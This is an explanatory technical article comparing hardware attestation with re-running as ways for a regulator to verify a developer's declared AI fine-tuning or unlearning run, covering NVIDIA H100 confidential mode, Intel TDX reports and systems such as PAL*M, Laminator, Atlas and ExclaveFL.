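# Hardware attestation of AI training and unlearning runs, compared with re-running them

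## What a check on a declared training run has to establish

AI companies make claims about which data they trained a model on, which data they excluded, and how they changed the model afterwards. Outsiders can rarely watch this work. Verifying a training run means giving a regulator, auditor or customer evidence that a particular computation produced a particular model, so that they need not take the company's word for it. Privacy law is one reason to want such evidence. Under rules like the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a person can demand the deletion of their data, but a model trained on that data may still reflect it. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer reflects specified data.

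Suppose a regulator orders a developer to remove specified material from a language model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers (also called weights) that determine what the model does. The developer fine-tunes the finished model, training it a little further, on about 52,000 records chosen to make it lose that material. The developer then submits a new model and states that the run took place as ordered, and the regulator wants proof.

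The sizes come from a real run in *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned the open model Llama-3.1-8B, about 15 GB of weights, on a public set of about 52,000 instructions with answers. The job took about four and a half hours on one NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU (the kind of processor that does the heavy arithmetic of training). This was ordinary fine-tuning with nothing to forget, but an unlearning run of this sort uses the same kinds of file and much the same kind of program.

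Regulators can and should question the new model to see whether the material comes out, but such tests are unreliable. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, cites work in which a model passed as unlearned under one criterion and failed under another. It also warns that a provider can choose which results to show. Evidence about the run itself is harder to cherry-pick, provided the regulator knows exactly what the developer is claiming.

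### The claim as a relation

The claim has this form:

*new model = Program(old model, data, settings, random seed)*

Chantasantitam and colleagues write nearly the same relation for any change to a finished model, and their system records a fingerprint of each term. They also list the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units a model reads and can be counted here as one of the settings. They give the random seed no separate term, but it should have one because anyone repeating the run needs it.

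Each term is only a name until the regulator can tie it to something definite.

- **Old model.** This has to be the model that the developer actually had in service. Otherwise the developer could start from some other model that never saw the material. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which deals with fine-tuning that a provider sells as a service, assumes that the provider has published a fingerprint of the starting model.
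- **Program.** The regulator needs to tie this to code that it, or somebody it trusts, has read. The libraries count too, since a back door in a library would do the job as well as one in the training script.
- **Data.** This means every record, in the order of use. A developer who repeats, swaps or reorders records can bias the result, so Chantasantitam and colleagues fingerprint each record together with its position in the dataset.
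- **Settings.** These include the number of passes over the data and the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. With a learning rate of zero the program would go through all its steps and change nothing.
- **Random seed.** The program derives its random choices from this starting number, including the order in which it draws records. If the developer can pick it freely, it can also try many seeds and keep whichever result suits it.
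- **New model.** The regulator has to tie this to the model that answers the public. Nothing else stops a developer from doing the run faithfully, handing in the result and continuing to serve the old one.

The relation can hold even if the declared program unlearns nothing. If a developer declares a program that leaves the weights unchanged and then runs it, its claim is accurate. Xue and colleagues state separately what unlearning should achieve. In its exact form, it should produce a model that is statistically indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without the unwanted data. The regulator has to use other means to determine whether the declared program comes close to this.

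A run is also a long chain of small steps, and the relation has to hold at every link. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write a single step as

f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ) = (θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁)

where θ stands for the weights, d for the batch of records used in that step, and s for the optimizer state, the running figures that a training program carries from one step to the next. An honest run has no step at which the equation fails. Their trainer is an adversary with full control of the training script, the data pipeline, memory and storage, and may slip in an update that it never declared. Suppose the program in the example takes eight records at a time. One pass over 52,000 records is then 6,500 steps, and the regulator wants all of them to check out and no undeclared 6,501st that teaches the model the deleted material again.

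### Hashes and signatures

The usual fingerprint is a hash, a short string of fixed length that a public formula computes from a file of any size. NIST's *FIPS PUB 180*, the United States government's standard for these formulas, calls one secure if it is computationally infeasible to find a file that produces a given hash, or to find two different files that produce the same hash. Changing even one bit of the file will almost certainly change the hash. The developer can therefore publish the hash of its 15 GB of weights without revealing the weights, and it cannot then pass off another file as the same model. It also cannot prepare a compliant model and a non-compliant one that share a hash.

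Hashes identify the old model, the dataset and the new model, but they don't show that the new model came from the other two. A developer can hash any two models and any dataset, and the list of hashes will look the same whether or not they are related.

A digital signature lets someone vouch for a claim in a way that others can check. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a linked public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature over a message, and anyone with the public key can check that this key signed exactly this message. If somebody alters the message afterwards, the check fails. If the developer holds the private key, the signature shows only that the developer made the claim, not that the claim is true.

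The signature begins to count as evidence if a device holds the key, keeps it from the developer, and signs only what the device itself has observed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement for chips that report on their own workload. The chip generates its own key pair, shares the public key before any measuring starts, and then signs its measurements with the private key.

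### A protected place to compute

Hardware attestation works only if part of the machine is out of reach of the person who runs it. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor built for this purpose. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body that promotes the technology, defines it as an environment where unauthorized parties cannot view or alter the data in use, or alter the code. Those parties may include the operating system, the system administrators and the owner of the infrastructure.

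Early versions gave protected programs little memory. Intel's first, in 2015, gave them 128 MB, according to Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues (2022), in *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified*. The model in the example needs more than a hundred times that. Programmers also had to split their software into a protected and an unprotected part.

Confidential virtual machines removed most of this trouble. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, with its own operating system, and a cloud company can run many of them on one physical server. A confidential virtual machine runs entirely inside the processor's trusted execution environment, so ordinary software works there without rewriting. Intel's version is called Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Chantasantitam and colleagues ran their fine-tuning in an Intel one with 128 GB of memory,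 connected to a GPU with its own protections.

### Remote attestation

The regulator is not in the room, and from a distance a real confidential virtual machine looks the same as a program that imitates one. Remote attestation is the procedure for telling them apart. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, set out its general architecture for the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that writes the internet's protocols. With Intel's hardware and the system of Chantasantitam and colleagues, the example would go like this:

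1. The regulator sends a challenge along with its request for the run. The challenge contains a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before.
2. When the confidential virtual machine starts, a trusted component of the processor hashes the image it starts from, which contains the operating system and the training program. This hash is the measurement. The program then does its work and hashes the old model, the data, the settings and the new model.
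3. The processor combines the measurement, the nonce and the program's hashes into one report. A small protected program that Intel supplies checks that the report is authentic and signs it with a key that the host machine cannot read. The GPU contributes a signed statement about its own condition.
4. The regulator checks the signature against a certificate that leads back to the manufacturer and checks that the nonce is the one it sent. It then compares the measurement with a reference value, the hash that the approved program ought to have.

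A developer can still start a doctored image under attestation, but the processor measures it and the regulator sees that its hash does not match the reference value. The check therefore depends on a good reference value. The regulator can get one by building the approved program from its source code and hashing the result, if the build comes out the same each time. For the same reason, *Attestable Audits* (2025), a design for signed safety tests of models, calls for published hashes and build steps that others can verify.

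The processor attests only to how the virtual machine started. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which applies attestation to the AI review of funding applications, describes the measurement as a hash of the protected environment's initial code and configuration. The regulator learns what happened in the following four and a half hours only from what the measured program recorded, so someone has to read that program first.

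A check also has to establish when the run happened. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a nonce proves that the device signed after the challenge was sent, but the values it signed may be much older. A regulator that sends a fresh nonce a year after the run learns little about the run's date. If the regulator sends the nonce with the removal order, and the approved program accepts it before starting work and signs only at the end, the run must have happened after the order.

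### When the suspect owns the machine

Hardware attestation was developed for a different problem. Typically, a hospital or a bank rents a server and does not want the cloud company to read its records. The customer is presumed honest and the operator is the suspect, but the operator has little to gain from physically tampering with its own servers. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) explicitly distrusts all the software that the provider controls and trusts the provider's physical infrastructure.

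A developer under a regulator's scrutiny may train in its own data centre, which makes it both the cloud's customer and its operator, while the regulator is neither. A cloud operator spying on a customer would want to read the protected memory, but a dishonest developer already knows its own weights and data and would want to forge the record of its run. For the regulator, the main secret in the machine is therefore the signing key, because anyone who extracts it can sign reports of runs that never took place.

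There is some precedent for protecting a system against its owner. Ménétrey and colleagues give the example of a viewer at home who tampers with video software to get around copy protection. Birkholz and colleagues note that a phone's owner must often be unable to extract its attestation key. But an AI developer, unlike most phone owners, can have hardware engineers and a great deal of money at stake.

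Current hardware may offer only limited protection against such an owner. The Confidential Computing Consortium lists the infrastructure owner among the parties to keep out, but leaves out of scope sophisticated physical attacks that need long or invasive access to the hardware, which an owner has. O'Gara and colleagues say that the physical security of current trusted execution environments is not designed for untrusted operators. Chantasantitam and colleagues let their adversary control the whole host machine but exclude physical attacks. Renting helps somewhat, because a developer training on another company's servers would need that company's help or negligence to get at the chips.

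Secrecy is useful here only for protecting developers' weights from the regulator. Developers do not want to hand their weights to a regulator, especially a foreign one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how parties that distrust each other could each supply encrypted data to a program they have all approved, running on specified hardware, and get back only a signed result.

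### Sign, re-run or mix

There are three ways to establish that the declared run produced the declared model. The developer can do the run inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), where the hardware signs a record binding the hashes of the inputs to the hash of the output, as Chantasantitam and colleagues do. Or the regulator can obtain the ingredients and repeat all or part of the run, an approach called proof-of-learning. In a recent version by Liu and Sharma, the trainer keeps a chained log of every step and the system replays a random sample of them. Their log is also signed, but in the practical version the signatures come from an obfuscated program rather than a special chip. The third way combines a small trusted component with untrusted hardware that does most of the computation. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a protected environment on the CPU holds the model's state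 and the source of randomness, an ordinary GPU computes the gradients (the directions in which to move the weights), and the CPU recomputes a random portion of the GPU's results to detect incorrect ones. All three methods check how the developer made the new model, but none tests what information the model retains.

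## How an H100 GPU in confidential mode proves what state it is in

The regulator in the example wants to know that a genuine H100 did the fine-tuning, that its protections were on and that nobody had tampered with its firmware, the low-level software that runs on the device. Confidential mode lets the GPU sign evidence on these points. NVIDIA opened the mode to early users in July 2023 and later made it generally available for single GPUs with version 12.4 of CUDA, its software platform for GPU programs.

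Whoever runs the machine decides whether confidential mode is on. *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), a talk by speakers from NVIDIA and Microsoft, explained that the host machine writes the setting into a small memory chip attached to the GPU. The setting takes effect only at the next reset, and every reset wipes the GPU's memory and keys. A third setting, for developers who are tuning their code, runs software through the same paths as confidential mode but with the protections off. A dishonest developer could do the whole unlearning run in this setting, and the training program would behave normally. The GPU's signed report records which setting is active, so the regulator has to check for "on" and reject anything else.

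### The identity key

Each H100 leaves the factory with its own private key burned into fuses, microscopic links that the manufacturer sets permanently. According to NVIDIA's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the company keeps the matching public key and destroys all other copies of the private key during manufacture. NVIDIA also issues a certificate for each chip, a signed statement that the public key belongs to a real NVIDIA GPU.

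*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study by IBM Research and Ohio State University, gives the most detailed outside account of the next steps. The checking software collects a chain of five certificates from the GPU and its driver, with NVIDIA's root certificate at the top. It discards the root it received and substitutes its own copy, because a compromised driver could otherwise supply a false root with a false chain beneath it. It then queries an NVIDIA service to see whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.

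The GPU signs its report with an attestation key, which the chip derives at each full reset by mixing its fused secret with hashes of its firmware. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key. A chip that starts with different firmware therefore gets a different attestation key.

### Secure boot and measured boot

When the H100 starts, it checks NVIDIA's signature on each important piece of firmware and runs the code only if the signature is valid (secure boot). It also stores a hash of the code for the report (measured boot). A signature check alone would let through an old version that NVIDIA signed before anyone found a flaw in it, but the hash lets the regulator see exactly which version is running.

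Several small processors inside the GPU share this work:

- **Foundation Security Processor.** This starts first. Its built-in boot code authenticates its firmware, and on some boards a separate microcontroller checks that firmware as well. It then checks the signature on the firmware for the GPU System Processor.
- **GPU System Processor.** This manages the GPU's resources and holds the GPU's end of the encrypted session with the confidential virtual machine.
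- **Secure Processor.** NVIDIA designed this one specifically for confidential mode. It sets up protected memory, produces the attestation report, wipes memory and checks signed commands.
- **Copy engines.** These move data in and out of protected memory, encrypting and decrypting it as they go.

The GPU does not store all of its own firmware. The driver, which runs on the CPU, places the code for the GPU System Processor in unprotected memory, where the GPU reads it. This is tolerable because the Foundation Security Processor verifies the code's signature before the code runs.

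It is not entirely certain which processor switches on confidential mode and handles attestation. Gu and colleagues point out that the 2023 talk names the Foundation Security Processor, while NVIDIA's patents name the Secure Processor. They think NVIDIA probably moved the functions from one to the other at some point, and that this makes no difference to security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. Their source for the boot order is a post by an NVIDIA engineer on the company's developer forum.

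### Protected memory and the encrypted session

In confidential mode, most of the H100's memory becomes a compute protected region, and hardware firewalls block the host machine and other GPUs from accessing it. The compute units cannot read or write outside this region, and the copy engines encrypt any data they move out of it. This mode also disables a debugging port and the performance counters, since an observer could infer from the counters what a program is doing.

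Data inside the region are unencrypted. Two papers on protected cloud systems, *C8s* (2026) and *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), describe confidential mode as encrypting the GPU's memory. But NVIDIA says it leaves the memory unencrypted because the memory chips share a package with the processor, which it considers enough to protect them from everyday physical attack tools. The later discussion of physical attacks examines whether that reasoning holds for a developer who owns the machine and can open it up.

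The weights and data still have to reach the GPU over a PCIe connection that an attacker can tap or alter, and a confidential virtual machine closes its memory to attached devices. When the driver loads inside the virtual machine, it and the GPU System Processor therefore carry out a Diffie–Hellman key exchange, in which each side contributes a value and both arrive at a secret that an eavesdropper cannot compute. They derive the session keys from this secret. Gu and colleagues counted 44 keys: six for the GPU System Processor, six for the Secure Processor and 32 for the copy engines. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the security company CENSUS, reports the same total from a separate test on Google's cloud.

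The driver then encrypts each batch of training records and places it in a staging buffer, which is ordinary memory that the host can see. A copy engine fetches the batch across the connection and decrypts it inside the protected region. Each message carries an authentication tag computed with the session key, so decryption fails if anyone has altered the message. Both ends also keep a running counter, so resending an old message doesn't work. Results go back by the same route.

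According to Nertney, the GPU will not open a new session without a reset, and a reset scrubs its memory. This helps the regulator, because a developer who wanted to move the GPU to a different virtual machine partway through the run, and train the model on something extra there, would have to erase the half-trained model from the GPU's memory first.

### The signed report

The confidential virtual machine can request a report at any time. It sends the GPU a nonce, and the GPU returns a report that contains this nonce and 64 records, each with a hash of some component or setting. The attestation key signs the whole. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud listed what the measurements cover:

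| What the GPU measures or reports | Examples |
|---|---|
| Settings fixed at manufacture | Fuses that control debugging, firmware revocation and confidential-mode features |
| Firmware on the GPU board | Everything loaded from the video BIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware |
| Firmware that the driver brings | Code for the security processors and the conditions under which it runs |
| Start-up state | PCIe firewall, debug interfaces |
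| Running state | Production or development policy, secure or insecure mode of each engine |
| State that changes in use | Engine settings programmed by drivers and other software |
| Plain-text information | Driver and video BIOS version numbers, GPU type, event log |

NVIDIA publishes the reference values as signed lists, one for each version of the driver and one for each version of the video BIOS. The checking software reads the version numbers from the report, downloads the matching lists, verifies their signatures and compares them with the report record by record. Any mismatch fails the check. If everything matches, the virtual machine can mark the GPU as ready, and the GPU will run CUDA programs only after that.

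H100s that nobody has tampered with sometimes fail this test. NVIDIA warned customers that it permanently switches off faulty memory channels on some H100s by programming more fuses, which changes the measurements. Older drivers did not account for the change and reported a mismatch. A regulator who treated every failed report as evidence of tampering would accuse some innocent developers. A sensible rule would let the developer update the driver and try again before the regulator draws a conclusion.

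### What the report leaves out

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* documents the results that its attestation software returns. Version 3.0 has 31 entries for each GPU, covering the certificates, the version numbers, whether the measurements match, whether secure boot is on, whether debugging is off, and whether the nonce is correct. No entry covers the program that ran, the data it read or the weights it produced, so an H100 that has just spent four and a half hours on the fine-tuning job can pass with the same results as an idle one.

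According to a reply on NVIDIA's developer forum, the "driver" measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and NVIDIA's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly". A user in the thread, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, had believed that a valid report covers the driver itself, until they compiled and loaded a modified driver for another purpose and the check still passed. The mistake is easy to make, because Nertney describes attestation as challenging "the GPU hardware and its associated driver, firmware, and microcode", and NVIDIA's published lists include one for the driver.

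CENSUS came to the same conclusion. It explained that the driver sets up the encrypted session and handles the keys, so a malicious driver could interfere with both while the GPU still accurately reported that its firmware was in order. In the example, the driver is part of the software the developer installs, so the regulator needs evidence about it from a source other than the GPU.

### Evidence from the CPU side

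That evidence has to come from the confidential virtual machine. Intel (2026) states in the documentation for its attestation service that a GPU alone is not a complete trusted execution environment and that the CPU supplies the measurements needed to establish trust in it.

An attestation report from an Intel machine contains a hash of Intel's module for managing confidential virtual machines, a hash of the virtual machine's initial firmware, and four registers that accumulate further hashes during and after start-up. It also has a 64-byte field that software inside the virtual machine can fill with any data.

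CENSUS tested whether an outsider could predict the right values. It built an Ubuntu image that bundled the operating system's kernel, initial files and start-up options, launched it on Google's cloud and compared the reported values with its own. One register matched exactly. CENSUS also reproduced the hash of the starting firmware with a Google tool, but Google does not publish that firmware's source code, so the match does not show what the firmware does. CENSUS did not try to predict another register, whose contents vary more between starts.

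If the driver or the training program sits on an unchecked disk, the developer can swap it without changing any of these hashes. CENSUS recommends preventing this with standard Linux features such as dm-verity, which checks every block read from a disk against a single stored hash. When that hash is part of the measured start-up options, the CPU's report covers the whole disk, including the driver and the training program. The regulator in the example would have to require a setup like this.

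### Joining the two reports

The regulator now has one statement from the CPU and another from the GPU. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), each has its own signing key and certificate chain, one leading back to Intel and the other to NVIDIA. A dishonest developer might start the approved virtual machine on one computer and get a valid GPU report from another. Using the same nonce for both would not rule this out, since the developer can send the nonce to the second computer.

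One remedy is to put the GPU's evidence inside the CPU's. In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware*, software in the virtual machine collects the GPU's report, adds some details about the machine, and embeds the result in the free field of the CPU's report, so that Intel's signature covers both. Since the field holds only 64 bytes, it presumably contains a hash of the combined evidence. Microsoft's design for Azure, presented by Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, works on AMD processors and uses a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip found in most PCs. An agent inside the virtual machine adds the GPU's measurements to the running hashes that the virtual TPM keeps, and the AMD processor attests to the virtual TPM.

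CENSUS had to chain the CPU and GPU reports by hand because Intel's combined service did not yet work on Google's machines. A server inside the confidential virtual machine created a fresh key pair and a certificate. It put the hash of the certificate, along with the client's nonce, into the free field of the CPU's report. The client checked that report, then opened an encrypted connection and confirmed that the server presented the same certificate. The client requested the GPU's evidence only over this connection, so the evidence had to come from the virtual machine it had just checked.

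Intel's service now combines CPU and GPU attestation. *Seamless Attestation of Intel® TDX and NVIDIA H100 TEEs* (Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues) describes software in the virtual machine that gathers evidence from the CPU and the GPU and sends it to Intel. Intel checks the CPU's evidence, forwards the GPU's to NVIDIA's verification service and returns one signed token with both results. According to Intel, a single request could cover up to eight GPUs by June 2026.

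In each of these designs, the link depends on the software inside the virtual machine, which must take the report from the same GPU with which it holds the encrypted session. The regulator can rely on the software to do this only because the CPU has measured it. An unmeasured driver would undermine both the link and the session.

Yeluri and colleagues also sketch how to use the combined evidence in confidential training. The owners of the model and the data encrypt them and leave the keys with a key broker, a separate service that releases them into the virtual machine only after both the CPU and the GPU have passed attestation. If the broker withholds the keys, the program exits. This suits a hospital that contributes records to somebody else's model, but it does less for the regulator, because the developer can train on its own data and weights anywhere.

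### An outside look at an undocumented system

Most of what the public knows about confidential mode comes from NVIDIA, which has released the source code of its kernel drivers but not of the GPU's firmware or CUDA. Gu and colleagues tried to reconstruct the rest in a paper at MLSys 2026, a machine-learning systems conference.

They used a server with two AMD processors and eight H100s, and assigned a single GPU to a confidential virtual machine because their system did not support more. They ran two such virtual machines with different versions of Linux, the NVIDIA driver and CUDA. Because they could not see inside the GPU, they monitored its communication with the surrounding software. They added logging code to the open-source drivers, and for the closed-source parts of CUDA, they loaded a modified version of OpenSSL, the encryption library that CUDA uses, and recorded each call to it.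 They then compared their observations with NVIDIA's patents, which contain more technical detail than its white papers but are written in broad legal language.

On an ordinary H100, the host machine can read many of the GPU's control registers, the small storage locations that hold its settings. The study tested the firewall with a program that acted as a curious host and read the entire 16 MB range in which these registers appear, four bytes at a time. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a nonzero value. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, and 1,042 locations, about 0.02%, still returned a nonzero value. The host needs some of those locations to manage the GPU, but NVIDIA has not published what they all contain, and the study called on it to do so.

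They then traced the traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU and found six different paths, each with its own way of protecting data:

| Path | What Gu and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU System Processor | Contents encrypted; surrounding queue information readable and open to alteration |
| Memory transfers through that processor | Contents encrypted; timing gives hints about size |
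| Reports of memory faults | Contents encrypted; the host can see that a fault occurred, which carries little risk |
| Management of memory shared by CPU and GPU | Most traffic encrypted; one set-up channel leaves its queue information exposed, though its commands are signed |
| Wiping of memory | Commands signed but readable; completion signals unprotected |
| CUDA traffic: data, weights and GPU programs | Unknown, because the software is closed |

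Several of these leaks matter far more to a hospital on a rented server than to the regulator, since in the example the developer owns the host. The regulator has more reason to worry about possible interference by the host. The researchers concluded that a host could reorder, repeat or omit some commands to the GPU System Processor, which may partly undermine the integrity of the computation. Those commands mainly manage the GPU's resources, and the researchers did not demonstrate a changed training result.

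The gap in the last row is more serious for anyone checking a training run, because the training records, the weights and the code that does the arithmetic all travel by that path. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA collecting session keys that match the copy engines and the Secure Processor, which fits NVIDIA's description. Beyond that, they offered what they called "reasoned speculation" about what the software ought to encrypt, so on this point the regulator still has to rely on NVIDIA's account.

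The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA's product security team and recommended encrypting the exposed queue information and making response times less revealing. Newer drivers already had separate keys for signing memory-wiping commands, whereas older ones reused an existing key. The experiments covered one GPU of one generation. Runs that spread a model over several GPUs use additional connections, which have their own protections and overhead.

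### What the regulator knows after a valid report

If the developer runs the job as ordered and the combined report passes every check, the regulator knows that a real H100, whose certificate NVIDIA has not revoked, answered the challenge. The GPU was running firmware that NVIDIA had signed and listed, in confidential mode, with debugging off. It had an encrypted session with a confidential virtual machine that started from the approved image. If the measurements extend to the disk, the regulator also knows that the image included the approved driver and training program.

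From the combined report, the regulator cannot tell which 15 GB of weights the program loaded, or whether they were the model that the developer had in service. Nor can it tell whether the 52,000 records were the ones in the removal order, whether the job ran to the end, or which model came out. If the program takes its learning rate from a file outside the image, the regulator cannot tell what that rate was either. These answers have to come from hashes that the approved program records, and Chantasantitam and colleagues use the 64-byte field to get those hashes signed.

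## The case for signing the run as it happens

Supporters of signing argue that the developer in the example has to do the fine-tuning anyway, so it may as well use a machine that keeps a record. The job runs once, and the signed record is ready when it ends. The regulator then checks the signature and compares the hashes, which takes seconds and needs no GPU.

The regulator also never has to see the 15 GB of weights or the 52,000 records. In *Laminator*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) expect this to make it easier for companies to trade models, because they could show compliance without disclosing a model or its data. The developer can give the same evidence to a regulator today and a customer next year without further work.

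Cryptography can do this without trusting a chip. A zero-knowledge proof can prove the result of a computation without revealing the inputs, but such proofs are slow for training. Duddu and colleagues cite 72 seconds for one pass over about 262,000 records with logistic regression, one of the simplest models in use. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite about 15 minutes for one training step of VGG11, an image classifier. At that rate, the 6,500 steps in the example would take about 68 days, and Llama-3.1-8B is far larger than VGG11.

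*ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2026) raises two objections to re-running. Repeating a large training job takes a lot of hardware, and the second run may end in a slightly different model because training is not fully deterministic. Supporters of re-running have answers to both objections, but signing the run as it happens avoids both problems if the signed record is good enough.

### Why the start-up measurement is not enough

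Guo and colleagues call evidence taken at start-up "static". It typically includes a hash of the training code but not of the dataset, which may not be available yet. With only this evidence, an auditor would have to re-run the job to check whether it produces the same model, and signing is supposed to make that re-run unnecessary.

The measured program fills this gap by taking hashes while it runs. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a different work from *Attestable Audits* (2025), explains that a regulator can trust a hash of weights it has never seen because the regulator can read the source code of the measured program that computed the hash.

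The result is an attested record. For a training run it has roughly this form:

*record = Signature(program measurement, operation, challenge, hashes of inputs, hash of new model)*

The chip's signature confirms only which program ran, and the program itself records the hashes of the files. If the approved program has a bug in its hashing code, the record will be wrong even though the signature is valid.

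### Laminator, Atlas and ExclaveFL

A program that hashes a dataset on disk and then reopens the file for training can end up training on different data, because a dishonest host can swap the file in between. Duddu and colleagues closed this gap by changing Python's file-opening function so that it copies the file into protected memory and hashes it in the same pass. The training library then works from the copy.

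The method was tested on six small classifiers, trained on census records, photographs of faces and film reviews. Everything ran on a CPU inside SGX, Intel's older trusted execution environment, which protects a single program. Hashing and signing added 0.32% to the running time of the shortest job and 0.01% or less to the jobs with faces and reviews. The longest job, a text model with about 2 million parameters, took two and a half days to train, and the record added 122 milliseconds. These percentages are small partly because the training was so slow. Llama-3.1-8B has about 4,000 times as many parameters, so fine-tuning it this way would be impractical.

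A faulty program can produce an accurate record, just as a declared program that unlearns nothing can. Duddu and colleagues give the example of differentially private training, which adds noise to limit what a model reveals about any one person. A mistake in the program could leave people without that protection even though the record is correct.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) extends the idea from single jobs to the whole life of a model, from cleaning the data to deployment. Its software hashes whatever enters or leaves each stage and signs a record with a key generated in the trusted execution environment. Each record also includes hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a model back through the stages that produced it. In preliminary tests, including fine-tuning BERT, an older text model, the system added less than 8% to training time, mostly for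 writing the records.

Atlas has two weaknesses for the example. It hashes whole files, which according to Chantasantitam and colleagues again allows data to change between checking and use when a program reads records from disk during the run. Its protection also does not extend beyond the CPU. Spoczynski and colleagues name poor support for attesting GPUs as an obstacle. Without GPU attestation, a tampered GPU could return the wrong weights, which Atlas would then hash and sign.

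ExclaveFL deals with federated learning, in which several organisations, such as hospitals or banks, train a shared model without pooling their data. Each participant runs its own machines and has to convince the others that it followed the rules, much as a developer has to convince a regulator. Guo and colleagues argue that ordinary trusted execution environments rely too heavily on secrecy, since researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from them through side channels such as timing and shared caches. They propose an "exclave", where the operator can read everything inside but change nothing. The only secret is the signing key, which stays in a separate security processor.

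This suits the regulator well, since the developer already knows its own weights. But only AMD can make the firmware changes that an exclave needs. The prototype uses a virtual TPM instead, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this gives slightly weaker guarantees, because the virtual TPM shares the main processor with software the attacker controls.

ExclaveFL protects data on disk with a Merkle tree. The owner hashes each block of the dataset, then hashes those hashes in groups, repeating until a single root hash is left. The program checks every block it reads against the root. The signed record contains the root combined with a random value, so that an outsider cannot identify a private dataset by hashing likely candidates. Each kind of task (training, adding noise, combining the participants' results, updating the shared model) runs in its own virtual machine and produces its own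 record. The auditor compares the output hash in one record with the input hash in the next, and the two won't match if somebody altered the file between tasks.

Training GPT-2, a text model with 124 million parameters, this way on four H100s reduced throughput by just under 10% compared with no protection. Confidential virtual machines alone accounted for about 4%. For a simulated job with 100 participants and 1,000 rounds, the auditor needed 19 seconds and 162 MB of storage to check the evidence.

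### What PAL\*M signs

None of these systems had fine-tuned a model the size of the one in the example, as Chantasantitam and colleagues did with PAL\*M. Their system defines a separate record for each kind of operation. The two that matter most here are training from scratch and changing a finished model:

| Item in the record | Training from scratch | Changing a finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Model architecture | Hash | Comes with the old model |
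| Old model | None | Hash |
| Tokenizer | Hash | Hash |
| Settings | Hash | Hash |
| Type of change | Not needed | Hash of an identifier |
| Dataset | Hash | Hash, if the change uses data |
| Existing add-on to the model | None | Hash, if there is one |
| New model | Hash | Hash |
| GPU's attestation | Included if a GPU did the work | Included if a GPU did the work |

An identifier for the type of change selects one function from a fixed list, which includes fine-tuning and quantization (storing the weights with fewer bits so the model takes fewer resources to run). An unlearning method would need its own entry, and adding one would change the program and therefore the measurement that the regulator has to approve.

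The regulator should check which files "new model" covers. Chantasantitam and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the old weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Their timings suggest that they hashed only the adapter as the output. With the dataset in memory, all the hashing for the Llama run took 28.76 seconds. Signing the answer to a single prompt, which involves hashing the full 15 GB model once, took 27.17 seconds of hashing, so hashing a second file of that size would have nearly doubled the fine-tuning total. If the developer then merges the adapter into the old weights, the merged model's hash won't appear in the record, and the regulator would need another record for the merging.

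Quantization raises the same difficulty because it also produces a file with a new hash. PAL\*M can sign a record of it, which lengthened the job for Llama-3.1-8B from 774 to 813 seconds. It can also sign a record of each answer a model gives, so the regulator could check that the model serving the public is the one from the run. This raised the time for a single prompt from 15 to 43 seconds, because the program hashes the whole model first. For 50 prompts in one session, the time rose from 227 to 256 seconds.

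### From the request to the signed quote

In PAL\*M the party that requests the work, which Chantasantitam and colleagues call the initiator, need not be the party that checks it. The regulator can play both roles, or it can receive the evidence months later from somebody else. The protocol follows the usual pattern of remote attestation, from the measurement at launch to the regulator's checks at the end. In between, it runs as follows:

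1. The initiator sends the name of the operation, a challenge and the inputs. If the files are large or secret, it can name a place to download them or a model that the developer already holds.
2. The host saves everything to disk. Nobody trusts the host, so nothing that it stores counts as evidence yet.
3. The virtual machine loads the inputs into protected memory, hashes what it has loaded and runs the fine-tuning on the GPU. It then hashes the new model.
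4. It puts the operation, the challenge and all the hashes into the free field of Intel's report, presumably as a single hash made with SHA-256, the standard formula that PAL\*M uses.
5. The CPU adds an authentication code, a checksum that only somebody with the processor's internal key can compute.
6. The report passes through the host to Intel's signing program. That program recomputes the code, so it notices if the host has changed anything, and only then signs. The signed result is the quote, which the initiator hands to the regulator, along with the new model if it is not secret.

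The host handles the data at step 2 and the report at step 6, and could tamper with either. The hashes expose tampering with the data, since the program computes them from what reached protected memory, and the authentication code exposes tampering with the report.

The challenge is harder to get right. Chantasantitam and colleagues recommend deriving it from a timestamp, because the regulator may not take part in the run. That works if someone independent supplies the time. A developer that acts as its own initiator could presumably enter any date, so a nonce sent with the removal order is safer.

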